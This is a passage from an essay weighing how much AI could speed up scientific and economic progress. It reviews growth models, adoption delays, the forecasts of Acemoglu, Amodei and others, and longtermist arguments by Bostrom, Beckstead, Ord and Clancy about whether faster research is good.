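In Jones and Tonetti's projections, machines take over research tasks as well as ordinary ones. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than in either case, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti agree with Bayesian Investor that weak links slow growth, but they disagree about how long the weak links will last.

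### Curing one disease leaves the others

Health has weak links too, because a person saved from one disease can still die of another. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, calculated that German life expectancy at birth would rise by 3.25 years if nobody died of cancer and every other risk stayed the same. Similar studies found gains of 3.6 years for Dutch women, 4.1 for Dutch men and between two and three for Americans. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, ending heart disease would add almost four years.

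A simple calculation gives similar gains, though they may seem surprisingly small. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Germany. If a cure cut the risk of dying by a quarter at every age, each person would have the risk of someone 3.3 years younger.

The average also hides how much a cure would help patients. The quarter of people who would otherwise have died of the disease would live about 13 years longer, and the rest would gain nothing.

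By the same calculation, a second cure is worth more than the first. If another disease also causes a quarter of today's deaths, curing both would halve the original risk and add eight years in total, 3.3 from the first cure and 4.7 from the second. This supports the argument about AI, because a tool that speeds up research on every disease makes each cure more valuable, which a breakthrough against one disease can't do by itself.

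### Factories and electric motors

Some discoveries take a long time to spread even when they are clearly useful. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". According to History News Network, London and New York had power stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient. By David's figures, electric motors then supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by 1920, and productivity did not rise quickly until that point.

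Steam-powered factories had several floors packed around one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor. Buteau writes in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that this achieved almost nothing. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would pull down a working factory to get a better layout, so the change had to wait for new buildings.

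Companies also had to wait several years for the benefits of computers, according to studies that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records eventually cut their costs if they were in cities with plenty of health IT workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later and had seen little benefit.

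Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls before it rises. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a month. For a year, ten of them stop producing to work out how to use a new technology, so output falls to 90 units a month. Statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity, because they don't count better procedures as output. The next year, the ten return to production, and the company makes 120 units a month.

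This makes early figures hard to interpret. A company that wasted its money on AI and one that is usefully reorganising itself can look the same for the first year or two. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson did find the eventual rise in data on companies that invested in information technology, so there is evidence for the pattern.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that AI might slow science, expect AI to spread slowly. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that AI's large effects will come "on the timescale of decades". They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but only as fast as people and institutions could adapt.

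Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people start using the products, and much later everyone changes how they work to make full use of them. A sudden advance in the method speeds up only the invention stage.

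Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a column about their essay, notes that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. Hospitals have reason to be careful. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases.

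One reply is that AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. Nearly 40 per cent of American workers used generative AI in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, according to a survey cited by Baily and colleagues. Electric motors took about four decades to supply half of factory power. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, commented that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier companies. AI has probably spread this fast mainly because people can use chatbots on the phones and computers they already own.

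Trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around it, however. The latest figures that Baily and colleagues collect show wide but shallow use:

| American group | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms in the Census Bureau's survey, March 2026 | 17% |
| Workers who had ever used AI at work, late 2025 | 50% |
| Workers who used AI every day, late 2025 | 13% |

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey in November 2025 found that 88 per cent of firms used AI, but it mostly covered large corporations. Baily and colleagues studied how AI is spreading in four industries, including health care and electricity. Common obstacles were regulation, high costs and a shortage of skilled staff.

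Another reply is that AI can help people adopt it. In a comment under *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one reader argues that many delays come from the limited number of people who can understand an innovation and fit it into existing work, and from their limited productive hours. In the case of the hospital records, if hospitals struggled because they had no IT specialists nearby, an AI system that could do a specialist's job would remove the main obstacle. It would do less for a hospital where doctors disagree about who should be responsible for a computer's mistakes.

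The delay also depends on the discovery. AI may take decades to change how a hospital works, but a pill that AI helped design can fit into the hospital's existing routine straight away. If drug researchers adopt AI quickly, slow adoption by hospitals is a weaker objection to the argument about research than it first appears.

### Physical delays and chosen rules

Discoveries also have to wait for approval, construction and investment. Some of this waiting is unavoidable, and some comes from rules that people could change.

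| Delay | Physical part | Part that people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a drug | How long the disease and any side effects take to develop | How much evidence regulators want, and whether trial phases can overlap |
| Building a factory or power station | Making the parts and assembling them | Permits, legal appeals and queues for a grid connection |
| Replacing old equipment | How many new machines factories can make | How much people save and invest |
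| Changing professional practice | How fast people learn | Licences, legal liability and what insurers pay for |

Covid vaccines show how much of the delay between discovery and use people can remove. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop, but American regulators authorised this one in December. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped the phases of their trials. But companies still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, and that wait was short only because the virus was spreading so fast.

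Rules that require drug trials may be good ones even though people could change them. About two thirds of drugs fail their first real test of whether they work, so without trials patients would take many useless medicines.

Replacing buildings and equipment takes longer. Jones and Tonetti assume that 5 per cent of them wear out each year. At that rate, half of what exists today will still be in use in 13 or 14 years. If someone invented a much better furnace tomorrow, factories could switch faster than that only by scrapping furnaces that still work.

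Price can also limit use. Gandjour calculates that German health spending would more than triple if a complete cure for cancer were priced at what insurers now pay for each extra year of life from new cancer drugs. Much of that price comes from patents, which are also a policy choice. Even with cheaper copies after patents expire, spending would rise to 2.35 times its present level.

A fixed delay between discovery and use does not reduce the time saved by an earlier discovery. If every drug takes ten years to get from discovery to patients, a drug discovered three years early reaches them three years early. The gain shrinks only when discoveries have to queue, like the untested hypotheses in Google's survey. If hospitals can run trials of only 100 new drugs a year, AI that raises the number of candidates to 150 helps patients only if it also makes the 100 chosen for trials better. Shortening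 the delay would bring forward everything in the queue, including discoveries made without AI.

Harmful uses of AI may face fewer delays than beneficial ones. Criminals who use AI to attack the financial system, for example, don't have to wait for regulatory approval or a new factory. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

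### Ordinary work or research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development), published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Responding to AI company leaders such as Hassabis and Amodei, who emphasise science, they argued that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. Soon afterwards they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

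Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Companies' research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for publicly funded research, which has a smaller budget but probably wider benefits. That brings the contribution of research to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more buildings and equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

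They also estimate that a 1 per cent rise in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, around five times the effect of a 1 per cent rise in research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. If AI can do both kinds of work, most of the money and most of the gain should therefore be in ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will automate ordinary jobs before it automates research. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies. In their view, an AI system that could do all this could already do most other jobs.

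*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reaches a similar result from economic theory. It finds that fully automating production would raise growth greatly even if people still did all the research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect. In one example, land earns 5 per cent of income and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Output grows by about 1.5 per cent a year if machines and buildings earn a third of income, as they do now, but by 20 per cent a year if machines do all the work and earn the other 95 per cent.

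One fifth probably understates research's contribution to growth. Companies keep buying equipment partly because researchers keep inventing better kinds, since a worker gains little from a tenth identical lathe. In the standard growth model, if equipment and buildings earn 40 per cent of income, each point of growth from research leads to enough extra investment to bring the total to 1.67 points. Research would then explain about 35 per cent of the growth in output per hour, still well under half. Erdil and Barnett also say that even if research caused all the productivity growth that investment doesn't explain, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1 per cent rise in research would raise output only half as much as a 1 per cent rise in labour.

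The best reply is that AI research will probably be among the first jobs AI takes over. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect this. AI researchers are expensive, the work happens on computers, few regulations apply to it, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. The work also tolerates failure, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. A single bad step can ruin a project, as Benjamin Jones argues, but a laboratory can still do well after many ruined projects if one succeeds.

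Events since then support this reply. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's own AI research and development, although only 17 per cent of American firms had reported using AI at all that March. This evidence covers only AI research, and Erdil and Barnett's point about physical work is stronger in medicine and chemistry.

A commenter on the same post adds that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it would add to the economy. National income counts what people spend on a drug but not the extra 13 years the patient lives. Someone who cares most about health will therefore value research more than Erdil and Barnett do. In reply to similar criticism, Barnett said that technological progress also depends on ordinary work, such as building laboratories and putting inventions to use. AI that did this work would also speed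 up progress, even if it did no research.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, an AI breakthrough could still matter more than a comparable one in another field, but mainly because AI can do ordinary work in almost every industry rather than because it speeds up research. Counting only the discoveries it speeds up would then leave out most of its value.

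## How much acceleration to expect

Forecasts of what AI will do in a decade range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent to a century's worth of technological progress. The forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become and how much it will be held back by slow experiments and institutions. They also measure different things, and the best-known low estimate leaves out research.

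### Forecasts for the whole economy

The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, adds up what AI could save on each task in the economy. The formula, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lets readers try with their own numbers, is:

**productivity gain = share of the economy AI could affect × share of that worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs**

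Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour and equipment. Acemoglu multiplies 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 per cent to get a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. He treats this as an upper limit and lowers his estimate to about 0.55 per cent, because most studies of AI have measured easy, well-defined tasks.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60, 50, 40 and 57 per cent into the same formula and get 6.8 per cent. Each input is at most three times Acemoglu's, but their product is ten times as large as his. In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues used a similar method to estimate gains over six years in three scenarios. Their estimates range from 0.7 to 13.4 per cent.

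Acemoglu's estimate covers only the tasks that AI takes over or helps with. Agrawal and colleagues point out that he leaves out any effect on science because he thinks large changes there are unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore isn't evidence about how much AI would speed up research if it did change science.

In June, Acemoglu still held to his estimate of about 0.55 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He added that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly every task), and doubted that it was near. In posts from October, collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he wrote that current models have impressive capabilities and that AI could be transformative. But he suspected that AI companies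 were building "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

A gain of 0.55 per cent over ten years is about 0.05 percentage points a year, too small to detect in national statistics. A much larger gain should eventually show up there. In March 2026, Imas judged in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised figures showed signs of such a gain, though he did not consider the matter settled.

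Most forecasters expect growth between Acemoglu's figure and an explosion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. In every group, the median forecast was for American economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Standard forecasts are 2.0 per cent for the medium term and 1.7 per cent for the long term. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy 5 per cent larger after a decade.

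Karger and colleagues found that the median respondent in each group forecast modest growth despite expecting substantial advances in AI by 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, stopped collecting answers in February 2026, months before the autumn's mathematical proofs.

In September, Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI's capabilities were already exploding. They still thought economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggested 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent. Over 15 years, an economy would almost double at 4.5 per cent annual growth and become nearly six times as large at 12.5 per cent.

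### Research that relies on computers

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2024), estimate the effect of AI on research itself. Their argument is that AI makes research depend more on computers and less on people. The number of researchers grows slowly, but a growing economy can keep buying more computers. In their model, the long-run rate of progress is:

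**growth in knowledge = (a + b) / (β − a) × growth in the number of researchers**

Here *a* is the percentage rise in new ideas from a 1 per cent rise in research equipment, *b* is the percentage rise from a 1 per cent rise in researchers, and β is the strength of diminishing returns. If β is 0.5, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4, knowledge grows 1.25 times as fast as the number of researchers. If AI shifts 0.1 from *b* to *a*, that ratio rises to 1.67, so knowledge grows a third faster.

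This increase is permanent, unlike the effect of a one-off rise in research input. Faster growth pays for more computers, which lead to more ideas and so to more growth.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured *a* using 151 image-recognition neural networks published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated that research using deep learning would rely about five times as heavily on equipment as American science and engineering does now. If all American research worked this way, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

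The word "all" is the weak point, because image recognition research is about computers and done on them. A chemist who adopts deep learning still needs a laboratory and people to work in it, so the shift towards computing would probably be smaller. In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), researchers from MIT FutureTech, the group where all three worked, call themselves "cautiously ambivalent" about AI company leaders' predictions of a revolution in science.

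### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI will bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. Those five to ten years start only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies. By late 2026 AI could prove famous unsolved theorems, as the definition requires, but Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research.

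Amodei thinks such a system would be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing an experiment on cells that replaces one on animals.

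The central step concerns where progress in biology comes from. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of it. He gives three reasons for thinking that more talent would multiply these discoveries:

- A small number of scientists make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
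- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- They often come from small projects that few people thought promising, so money was not the main obstacle.

He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

The reasons are suggestive but not strong. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and students, which would also help them succeed again. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity partly because we know how it turned out. In the 1980s it was one of many oddities in bacterial DNA, and a clever researcher might reasonably have studied a different one. The tenfold figure also assumes that the rest of biology follows from the major discoveries. If half of progress came from other work that continued at its old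 pace, biology as a whole would advance only 5.5 times as fast.

Amodei limits his guess to a tenfold speedup because experiments often have to follow one another. Suppose a treatment depends on ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months. They would take at least five years however intelligent the AI was, but AI could run a thousand such projects in parallel. For this reason, he is more open to 1,000 years of progress in ten years than to 100 years in one. His guess is close to the ninefold limit that Benjamin Jones's formula gives when experiments take a third of a field's budget.

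Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of a drug's effect, so a drug three times as effective needs about a ninth as many. He expects testing and approval to take about a year for much better drugs. That is plausible for an infection that kills quickly, but less so for Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades.

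Some of Amodei's examples of a century's progress go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and the 95 per cent reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years. He also suggests that people could live to 150. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so 75 extra years would require the risk at every age to fall by a factor of more than 600. Curing diseases one at a time could not plausibly do that, and he is counting on drugs that slow ageing.

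In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but thought that human failings, laws and institutions would hold progress back more than Amodei allows. Amodei doesn't expect ever greater intelligence to remove the limits on progress. In a later interview, quoted in the forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a godlike machine would be much better than 100 million geniuses at some biological problems.

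### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology in general, but they reach it by counting research input:

1. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. The amount of research AI could do therefore grows about 25-fold a year. Human research grows by about 4 per cent.
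2. At some point, probably within two decades, AI will do as much research as all human scientists together. From then on, total research input grows at nearly AI's rate.
3. A century of progress in a decade requires research input to rise about 600-fold over the ten years.
4. Even if companies could no longer train larger models and AI did not speed up its own improvement, AI research would grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

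The 600-fold requirement allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. First, researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so progress rises only with the 0.75 power of their number. Going ten times as fast would take 21.5 times as many researchers (21.5^0.75 is about 10). Second, ideas get harder to find, so to maintain that pace the number of researchers would have to grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times today's growth rate. Ten years of that growth would multiply the number by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29).

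The margin is so large that moderate errors in the growth rates hardly affect the result. It depends much more on whether thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by requiring ten times as much research input. In Jones's model, with a bottleneck parameter of −1, no multiple of research input would be enough, because the slow tasks would still set a ceiling.

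They reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that people whose thinking is no longer needed could run experiments instead, and that robots could later do the same. These replies have some force, because shrinking the slow tasks or doing more of them at once would raise Jones's ceiling.

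They also reply, less convincingly, that the slowest fields don't limit the average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. But their model measures technology by productivity, which grows by about 1.25 per cent a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. Charles Jones and Tonetti found that infinitely productive software would raise total output by only a few per cent. So a few fields probably couldn't raise productivity 3.5-fold, though they could produce a century's worth of theorems and programs.

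### Where the estimates differ

| Estimate | What speeds up | Size | Period | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | American productivity | At most 0.66% in total | 10 years | Companies profitably automate under 5% of the economy, and science doesn't change |
| Karger and colleagues' survey, 2026 | American economy | 2.5% a year instead of 2.0% | Medium term | AI advances, but the economy responds slowly |
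| Benjamin Jones, 2025 | Living standards | 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, making people about 50 times richer than today instead of 15 | 150 years | A modest speed-up lasts |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | American productivity | Grows 1.7 to 2 times as fast | Long run | All research comes to rely on computing as deep learning does |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Rich economies | 4–5% a year | 10–15 years | AI becomes extremely capable, but its effects arrive late |
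| Amodei, 2024 | Biology and medicine | About 10 times as fast | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Talent limits the major discoveries |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Technology in general | At least 10 times as fast | 10 years after AI matches human research | Thinking can largely make up for slow experiments |

Acemoglu and Amodei disagree mostly about how capable AI will be. Acemoglu expects AI to take over about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term, while Amodei assumes a system that can do almost everything a biologist does. Since Acemoglu says huge gains would need something close to AGI, he might expect much more if he thought such a system was coming.

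Moll and Imas disagree with Amodei about bottlenecks. They accept that AI is becoming extremely capable, so an even better model would not change their minds, but faster adoption might. Cowen disagrees with Amodei in the same way. Amodei differs less from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and their disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. The wide gaps between fields in Anthropic's scenarios suggest that no single estimate of the speedup will fit every field.

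Some of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what to measure. If AI compressed 50 years of medical progress into five, patients would gain much more than national income would show. Papers are the easiest output to count but probably the worst guide to progress. Researchers also use "transformative" differently. Agrawal and colleagues would apply it to a rise in long-run growth from 2 to 4 per cent, while Benjamin Jones reserves it for a tenfold speed-up.

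Amodei and Acemoglu could both be right. Acemoglu's decade runs from 2024 to 2034. If powerful AI arrives in 2032, Amodei's five to ten years will end between 2037 and 2042.

### The record of past forecasts

People who expected AI to improve quickly have recently made more accurate forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Skilled general forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

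The forecasts were much too low. The general forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

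In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics.

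Two weeks later Ege Erdil, who had argued that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, gave a longer timeline in a debate on Patel's podcast. Erdil estimated about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Progress in mathematics is better evidence about AI research than about fields such as biology, where results are harder to check, so Patel's forecast for AI researchers is easier to defend than the one for all experts.

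### Why better AI does not settle the question

Todd's scores concern what AI can do and what people pay for it, not how fast science is moving. In the trial with social scientists, a capable coding agent led to more projects but no extra papers within six months. A forecaster could have predicted the agent's test scores perfectly and still have been wrong about the number of papers.

If forecasters have underestimated AI's progress, they probably also expect AI systems that can do research to arrive later than they will, so a speed-up might start sooner than forecast. How much research then speeds up depends on experiments, equipment and institutions, and we can learn little about those from test scores.

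To see how much each question matters, suppose that research continues at today's pace until AI can do a scientist's job, then speeds up immediately. The table shows the progress made between 2030 and 2045, in years of work at today's pace.

| Speed multiplier once AI is ready | AI is ready in 2030 | AI is ready in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 150 years | 60 years |

Making the date ten years earlier multiplies progress by 1.5 if the speed-up is twofold and by 2.5 if it is tenfold. Raising the speed-up from twofold to tenfold multiplies progress by three with the later date and by five with the earlier one. On these figures, the disagreement about bottlenecks matters more than the one between Patel and Erdil about dates, although the date makes more difference if the bottlenecks are weak than if they are strong.

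Forecasts of scientific progress are harder to score than forecasts of AI because there is no agreed measure of scientific progress. Biologists could check part of Amodei's forecast by counting major new techniques, provided they agreed beforehand on what would qualify. If biology now gets about one a year and he is right, it should get about ten a year soon after powerful AI arrives.

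## Whether speeding up all research is good

Research has produced weapons as well as medicines, and a breakthrough that speeds up all research could lead to both sooner. An AI breakthrough might then matter more than others because it does more harm. Whether speeding up all research is good depends largely on how much weight one gives to people who don't exist yet, and on whether faster research changes humanity's chance of surviving.

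### Delay and survival

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses when technology arrives late. With advanced enough technology, people could settle other stars. Our galaxy belongs to a supercluster with about 10 trillion stars, and Bostrom assumed that each could support 10 billion people. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

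Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though speed might seem more valuable than almost anything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change when humans settle them by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point loses just as much on average. By the same arithmetic, getting everything ten years sooner wouldn't be worth an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which loses 1,000 years on average.

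Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should focus on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. This conclusion depends on counting people in the distant future as much as people today. At the 5 per cent discount rate that Liu and Ma used, benefits more than a century away make up less than 1 per cent of the value of a steady stream of benefits. A ten-year delay would then be a serious loss.

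### Going faster along the same path

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguishes speeding up the world's development from changing its trajectory. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mainly sped up development. The American constitution changed the world's trajectory, because its drafters could easily have written a different document and later generations have found it hard to amend. Extinction would be the most extreme change of trajectory.

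Beckstead thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that humanity will last a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance that it will last 100 trillion. On those odds, humanity would last at least 10 billion more years on average. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 years on average, whereas he expects people could speed up development by decades at best.

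Even if a rival would soon have made the same AI advance, as with Edison's light bulb, who made it first could still change how AI develops. For example, the first company might be much more careful than its rival.

Faster progress can also affect whether humanity survives. Beckstead supposes that nuclear war has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity over the next century, and that making the century's progress in 99 years would cut this risk by 1 per cent. That lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 100 million, but with 10 billion years at stake, it adds 100 years on average. He accepts that someone who assumed speed raises the risk could instead get a loss of 100 years. Either way, the effect on survival is worth far more than having everything a year sooner.

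### Ord's curve

Toby Ord analyses the same problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. He draws a curve showing how people's quality of life rises over time as progress continues. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he measures the value of the future as the area under such a curve. A burst of progress that leaves the world a year ahead moves the whole curve a year to the left.

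Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that humanity has five years left. This year is worth 1, and each later year is worth 1 more than the one before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, and the end comes on the same date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, and the end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

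If something outside human control, such as the sun burning out, ends humanity on a fixed date, people skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 6. If progress causes the end, for instance through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, they skip a year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

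Nobody knows which case applies, but the table gives a break-even rule. Being a year ahead is good on average if:

**chance that the end date is fixed > value of a year now ÷ value of a year at the end**

In the example, the chance has to be more than one in six. If the final years were ten times as good as the present, it would only have to be more than one in ten. Speeding up progress can therefore be worthwhile even if it will probably bring the end closer, provided life gets much better first.

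Ord's argument allows that progress may be better than standing still. He objects that historians and economists have shown only that progress has improved people's lives so far, and we can't tell from this whether it has also brought humanity's end closer. One reader replied that if the present is worse than nothing, because of the suffering of animals on factory farms, then skipping a year of it is a gain. Ord allowed that this could be right, but it is very different from the usual case for progress.

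Even if the date of humanity's end is fixed, being a year ahead is worth less than one final year, however long humanity lasts. Reducing the risk of extinction is worth more the longer the future is. The AI advance that brought later discoveries forward by 17 days would put humanity only 17 days ahead.

Ord's calculation also assumes that everything moves forward together, including laws and moral attitudes. AI might speed up science but not institutions, which would change the shape of the curve, for better or worse.

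### Clancy's model of dangerous science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of science against the danger that small groups could engineer deadly viruses. He expects advances in biology to eventually make this possible, starting what he calls the "time of perils". Clancy wrote the paper for his employer at the time, the funder Open Philanthropy.

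Clancy's model compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. The pause delays the benefits by a year, but it also delays the danger. Clancy explains on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the comparison also works for faster science, because science that ran 10 per cent faster for ten years would end up about a year ahead.

| Input | Clancy's value |
|---|---|
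| Rise in income from a year of science | 0.25% in every later year |
| Rise in life expectancy from a year of science | About 70 days |
| Time before the average person in the world benefits | 74 years |
| Start of the time of perils | About 2038 |
| Yearly chance that the world changes too much for past trends to apply | 2% |

Research can cause harm much faster than it delivers benefits. A new medicine takes decades to reach most of the world, but an engineered virus could spread everywhere in weeks.

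Clancy's simplest version concerns a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science exposes both of them to one more year of danger, but only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. The grandchild's higher income is worth 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's wellbeing, and the longer life is worth 0.26 per cent. The parent should be indifferent when:

**2 × extra yearly risk of death = 0.125% + 0.26%**

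The break-even risk is therefore about 0.19 per cent a year. In the full versions of the model, it is between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 14 experts on biological threats debated their predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of 0.0021 per cent a year, which Clancy compares to repeating the covid deaths of 2021 every 48 years. The experts' answers imply 0.0385 per cent a year, comparable to repeating those deaths every two and a half years.

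Both forecasts are well below break-even, so if engineered viruses can't end civilisation, faster science is good. In Clancy's preferred version of the model, if there is no time of perils, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The figure falls to 68 with the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and 48 with the experts'.

The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Leaving out a small correction, the break-even condition is then:

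**benefit of a year of science = extra chance of extinction × value of the future**

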